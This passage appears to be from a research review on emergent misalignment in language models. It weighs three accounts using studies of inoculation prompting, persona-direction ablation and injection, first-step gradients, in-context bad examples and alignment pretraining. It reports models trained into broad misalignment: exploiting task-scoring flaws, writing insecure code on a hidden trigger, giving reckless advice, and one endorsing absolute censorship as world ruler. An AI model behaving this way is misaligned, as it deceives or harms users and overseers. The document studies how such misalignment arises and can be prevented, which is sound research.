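Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models with a system prompt that draws out an unwanted trait, then tested them without it. In their simplest demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on the same answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters, under two different system prompts. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

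The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the prompt. The result for unpopular tastes is the most surprising because such tastes are harmless. Tan and colleagues propose that the model nevertheless treats these answers as a sign of malice, which the prompt accounts for.

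The content of the prompt matters. For insecure code, a prompt that described the model as helpful and honest but prone to subtle coding errors also worked. A near copy that left out the mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string. This rules out the simplest explanation, that any unusual prompt during training ties the behaviour to that prompt.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers to requests containing a trigger and 6,000 secure answers to requests without one. Calling the assistant evil did little to stop the trigger from causing misalignment. Saying that the assistant was evil only when the user's message contained an unusual token worked much better, even without naming the token. A useful explanation had to cover the secure answers as well as the insecure ones.

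Wichers and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time. According to Tan and colleagues, Wichers's team used small open models and found that inoculation let them learn new capabilities without compromising their alignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation on insecure code in Qwen2.5, where it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. The coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%, so the prompt had not worked by damaging the model.

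### Explaining away and removing the pressure

Tan and colleagues give two explanations for these results. The prompt may explain away the evidence of malice, so the model's default character doesn't change, or it may make the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. Drake and Eberstadt favour a version of the second explanation, in which the prompt means the persona is no longer an easy way to lower the loss.

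The pressure is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *p* be the probability of the bad training answer and *s* its log odds. The loss is $-\log p$, and gradient descent pushes *s* upwards with a strength of

$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=1-p.$$

If *p* is 1%, the push is 0.99. If the prompt raises *p* to 90%, the push falls by about nine-tenths, to 0.1. The calculation doesn't include who wrote the answer.

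However, the two explanations become the same if the model predicts by mixing speakers. Suppose the prompt *x* gives probability *π* to a malicious speaker and $1-\pi$ to a careful one, and let *λ* be the log odds of the malicious speaker. Differentiating the probability of the answer *y* gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\log p(y\mid x)=p(\text{malicious}\mid x,y)-\pi.$$

The right-hand side is how much reading the answer should change the probability that the speaker is malicious, so the gradient pushes the model towards malice exactly as much as the evidence warrants. If the user has asked for insecure code, a malicious speaker and a benign one would both supply it, so the answer does not change the probability and there is no push. If the prompt has already said that the assistant is malicious, *π* is close to 1 and the push is again almost zero.

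To separate the explanations, researchers would need prompts that make the bad answers equally predictable but differ in what those answers imply about the speaker. That difference should still matter under explaining away, but not under the pressure explanation if it concerns only surprise. Tan and colleagues' effective prompts differed from their placebos in both predictability and implication.

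One experiment shows that a prompt can acquire its inoculating effect through training. Researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of these names as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals. Bob's habit of speaking Spanish explains the Spanish answers and makes them more predictable, so the result fits both belief updating and optimization side effects.

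Behaviour after training is harder to reconcile with explaining away. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues found that even the opposite of an inoculation prompt could bring the behaviour back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same for an invented token that marked a "quarantine" environment during training. A prompt with this token raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on questions like those in training and from 17% to 37% on others. Negating the prompt often failed to prevent the effect, though results varied widely between training runs. If the model had learned only that bad behaviour belongs in quarantine, telling it that it was not in quarantine should have kept it well behaved.

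*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by the internal states they produce in Qwen2.5 models. More of the suppressed behaviour returned when a prompt brought the model closer to its state during inoculated training. This closeness predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did, so similar wording is not the whole explanation. The finding is a correlation, and such a state could represent a belief about the speaker or just a learned cue.

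### Removing the persona before it forms

Nadaf tried to distinguish between the accounts by intervening on the persona subspace described earlier. That subspace comes from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations on the same answers, paired once with a description of a reckless writer and once with a description of a careful one. There were 12 such pairs of descriptions for each of medicine, finance, sports and code.

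The resulting directions might represent a writing style, especially since the style subspaces overlapped more across fields than the persona subspaces did. Nadaf therefore measured how much of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace. It was 18%, compared with 10% for a subspace representing topics. Reckless writers seem to have a somewhat different style, but most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

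For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four directions at each of three layers and saved them before training any misaligned model. During training on risky financial advice, Nadaf ablated these directions at every token on every forward pass, and the gradient could not flow back along them either. Nadaf turned the ablation off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned.

| Intervention | Misaligned without it (%) | With the persona directions (%) | With random directions (%) |
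|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations during training | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Remove from weight gradients during training | 26.7 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| Remove from activations after training | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
| Add to the original model | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |

Removing the persona directions during training prevented misalignment in every variation that Nadaf tried. Misalignment stayed at 0.02% after a second pass through the data, compared with 25.3% in ordinary training. It stayed at zero when the data were about extreme sports. The persona directions partly resemble the direction for the model's usual assistant character, with an average cosine similarity of 0.57. But removing only their component perpendicular to the assistant direction also prevented misalignment, so damage to the assistant character does not explain the result.

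Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model at several doses, measured as fractions of the typical length of an activation. Misalignment rose from zero at a dose of 0.10 to 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30, where 98% of answers were still coherent. At the next dose, 0.50, fewer than 5% were coherent. The original model therefore already contained circuits that could turn this direction into broad misbehaviour.

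Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the model's misalignment. Either the misalignment also has causes outside the subspace, or removal is less effective at this stage. Nadaf's data are consistent with both explanations.

The weight-gradient result shows that training can use the persona subspace without writing to it directly. Nadaf blocked changes along the persona directions in the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream, and misalignment stayed almost the same. Other weight changes can still produce the same activations once their effects pass through later layers. This is a reason to look for the vector in activations, as most tests of the vector account do, instead of in the weight update.

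### Did the model learn the narrow lesson?

Nadaf interprets the effect of removing the subspace during training as evidence for the belief-update account, because scattered side effects should survive the loss of a few directions out of 5,120. But the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The model gave the intended bad financial advice 90.2% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with the subspace removed. Nadaf had decided in advance that a successful intervention could reduce this figure by at most five percentage points. If the model never learned to give bad financial advice, the accumulation account also predicts no broad misalignment, because the side effects would have come from learning to give it.

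Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice may itself be part of the reckless persona, so that neither could be removed without the other, but the measurements cannot confirm this. Nadaf scored narrow behaviour with the same alignment ratings as broad misalignment, so any general improvement in the ratings would appear as a drop in both. A model trained on harmless data kept its narrow behaviour completely, but this scoring made that result almost inevitable. Checking whether the loss on the bad advice fell normally during training would help show whether the removal stopped the model from learning to give such advice or only from giving it later.

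The random control is also a weaker test than it looks, because four random directions contain on average only 4/5,120 (0.08%) of an activation's squared length. The persona directions contain a much larger share, so removing them disturbs the model more. Nadaf did not run a control that removed equally active directions unrelated to personas.

Good behaviour in the test is also hard to interpret because the removal is off by then. The model may have learned to give bad advice only while the directions were missing. Riché and colleagues suspected a similar dependence when they trained models with a temporary LoRA. Testing Nadaf's model with the directions still removed would reveal any such behaviour.

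Even without these problems, the removal and injection experiments would support the vector account more directly than the belief-update account, because they show that a small subspace has a causal role but do not vary the evidence. A strong version of the belief-update account implies that small movements along the subspace should hardly change the model's ordinary predictions, which would explain why fine-tuning moves the persona so easily. Nadaf tested this and found no such flat direction. The model's predictions changed with the square of the distance moved, as they did for random directions, and the related directions in weight space had about seven times the curvature of random ones.

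### The first step of training

A more direct test compares insecure code with its educational version before training has changed anything. Nadaf collected questions unrelated to code, each with a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$ of similar length. The margin is the average difference between their log probabilities:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\log p(a_i^+\mid q_i)-\log p(a_i^-\mid q_i)\right].$$

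The first step of the Adam optimizer follows the sign of each parameter's gradient, ignoring its size. The direction of the first step on dataset *D* is therefore approximately

$$u_D=-\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_D),$$

where $L_D$ is the loss on *D*. If $\nabla M\cdot u_D$ is positive, the step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones. The table gives the cosine between the two vectors.

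| Data used for the first step | Average cosine with the gradient of *M* |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| The same code with an educational request | 0.0178 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0316 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The first three rows match what the belief-update account predicts. On 69% of 75 groups of questions, insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than its educational version did, and a difference this consistent would almost never occur by chance. Educational and secure code did not differ reliably, which is consistent with the innocent request cancelling the effect of the insecure code. The step ignores the size of each gradient, so the difference between insecure and educational code could not have arisen merely because the educational request weakened learning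 in general.

But the difference is only about 7% of the total effect, and most of the effect is unrelated to bad intent. Harmless chat moved the model further towards misaligned answers than insecure code did, and pairs of mismatched requests and code moved it further still. The accumulation account explains this large shared effect more easily, although Nadaf did not identify its cause.

The small initial difference also did not lead to the expected behaviour. After 375 steps, *M* had risen by 39.5 nats (units of natural log probability) for insecure code and by 35.0 for the educational version. But when the judge scored freely written answers, the educational models were at least as misaligned as the others. So in this model, gradients and probabilities provide evidence for an effect of intent, but behaviour doesn't confirm it.

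Nadaf also applied the first-step test to inoculation prompting. A prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising reduced the push towards misaligned answers, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. This agrees with the behavioural results of Tan and colleagues, but Nadaf did not continue training to see whether the final model was less misaligned.

### Spreading bad data over four subjects

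The belief-update account predicts that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects will increase misalignment, whereas the accumulation account predicts a decrease.

Nadaf trained models on about 230,000 tokens of bad answers. When all the answers came from one field, the log probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 112 to 121 nats, depending on the field. When the answers came equally from code, medicine, finance and sports, it rose by 128 nats. The difference is small but in the direction the belief-update account predicts.

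Variety in the training data might raise the figure regardless of content, so Nadaf also trained a model on harmless data from four fields. For another comparison, Nadaf trained four separate LoRAs, each on a quarter of the budget, and added their weight changes. If the fields do not interact during training, this sum should act like the jointly trained model. The table gives the average rise in log probability, in nats.

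| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data from four fields, trained together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four LoRAs trained separately and added | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Harmless data from four fields | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training on bad data raises the log-probability of misaligned answers about 13 nats more than either the added LoRAs or harmless data does. Nadaf chose this measure in advance and counts the result in favour of the belief-update account. But joint training also made aligned answers much more likely, so on the full margin between misaligned and aligned answers, its advantage over the added LoRAs reverses from +12.6 to −9.2 nats. Its advantage over harmless data falls from 13.0 to 6.3 nats.

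The full margin is arguably the better measure of a belief. A model that has become more confident that the speaker is reckless should favour reckless answers over careful ones, but fine-tuning can raise the probability of both for mundane reasons such as a change in format. Nadaf could not explain why the aligned answers became more likely.

Neither comparison is decisive, even on Nadaf's chosen measure. Joint training usually works better than adding separate updates, whether or not the data have an author to make inferences about. Nadaf cites experiments with image classifiers in which adding eight updates preserved 91% of the specialized performance, compared with 99% for joint training. The belief-update account also predicts that the gap between bad and harmless data grows with the number of fields, but it is unclear whether this happens because Nadaf trained no model on harmless data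 from a single field.

The effect was also smaller than the threshold of about 47 nats that Nadaf had set for a meaningful interaction. Among the pairs of fields, finance and sports together exceeded the sum of their LoRAs by 6.0 nats, but the two pairs that included code showed no advantage.

The judged answers were inconclusive about the effect of breadth. The model trained on all four fields was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one field, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The model trained on code and finance reached 41.0%. Only 1.0% of answers were misaligned after training on the four harmless fields, so bad content clearly mattered. All of these results come from LoRA training on a single 14-billion-parameter model.

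### Bad examples in the prompt

A belief about the speaker should also respond to examples in a prompt, where there are no weight updates to cause side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave narrow bad examples to models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families, then asked harmless, unrelated questions. With 16 examples, 1% to 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. Misaligned answers appeared with as few as two examples, and larger models were typically more susceptible.

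So broad misalignment does not require training, and the accumulation account cannot explain the cases that arise without it. The belief-update account can, because 16 bad answers are evidence about the assistant whether they appear in a prompt or in a training set. Afonin and colleagues instead attribute the result to a conflict between being safe and following the context. Telling the models to put safety first reduced misalignment, and telling them to put the context first increased it. A model might therefore continue a pattern of bad answers without changing its estimate of the assistant's character.

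It is also unclear whether the examples have the same effect in a prompt as in fine-tuning. The rates of misalignment overlap with those in fine-tuning studies, but similar rates can have different causes. A proper comparison would use the same model, examples and questions in both settings and check whether the same kinds of misbehaviour appear. It could then add an innocent explanation to the examples. If both effects come from inference about the speaker, the explanation should reduce both, and a explanation that accounts for the answers better should reduce them more. If it reduced misalignment only when the examples were in the prompt, the effect of fine-tuning would have to be explained another way.

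### Changing the prior in pretraining

On the belief-update account, a model's response to bad data also depends on what it expected of AI assistants beforehand. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied that expectation by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different texts about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often each model chose the misaligned one.

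| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before further training (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31 |
| Web text plus about 1% on AIs that behave badly | 51 |
| Web text plus about 1% on AIs that behave well | 9 |

Pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs still reduced misaligned choices after the models were trained as assistants. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on this text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

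The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune all four models on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and no kind of pretraining consistently gave better results. After training on risky financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

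The simplest Bayesian model predicts this result, even though it looks like a failed prediction of the belief-update account. The difference between 34% and 9% is about 1.65 in log odds, less than the 2.3 that a single insecure answer added in the earlier example of the malicious programmer. If the training examples count as independent evidence, thousands of them would overwhelm a change of this size in the prior, and pretraining could delay the misalignment by only an example or so.

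The model behind that defence also wrongly predicts near-certain misalignment after a few examples. Adding the third possibility discussed earlier, an otherwise normal assistant with one bad habit, avoids this error. Pretraining should then offer lasting protection if it makes the malicious assistant less likely relative to the one with a bad habit.

Tice and colleagues' documents may not have done that. They described AIs that avoided deception and the pursuit of power in high-stakes situations, but said little about assistants that give bad financial advice and otherwise behave well. Pretraining a model on stories about such assistants would test the belief-update account better. Researchers could also test for misalignment after every few training examples, since a different prior might change how quickly it appears even if the final rates are similar.

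### The findings and the three accounts

The table sets the main findings against each account. "Neutral" means that the account predicts neither the finding nor its opposite.

| Finding | Vector account | Belief-update account | Accumulation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An educational request largely prevented misalignment in the original study, but not in Qwen2.5-14B | Fits if the request changes whether the push lowers the loss | Predicts the first result but not the second | Predicts the second result but not the first |
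| Inoculation works when the prompt describes the behaviour | Fits if the prompt supplies the push | Predicts it | Fits if the prompt reduces the weight changes |
| Negated inoculation prompts can bring the behaviour back | A constant vector alone does not explain it | Hard to explain from the prompt's meaning | Neutral |
| Removing the persona subspace during training prevents misalignment | Supports a small subspace | Fits | Counts against it, unless the model failed to learn the narrow lesson |
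| Adding a persona direction to the original model causes misalignment | Strong support | Fits | Neutral |
| Removing the subspace after training eliminates a third of misalignment | Supports a partial role | Neutral | Fits if side effects cause the rest |
| The first step on insecure code favours misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on educational code | Neutral | Predicts the difference | Better explains the much larger shared effect |
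| Spreading bad data over four fields has mixed effects | Neutral | Weak support, which depends on the measure | Weak evidence against it, with the same limitation |
| Bad examples in a prompt cause misalignment | Neutral | Predicts it, though copying could also explain it | Cannot explain it |
| Pretraining on well-behaved AIs does not protect against bad data | Neutral | Fits if the data overwhelm the prior | Fits |
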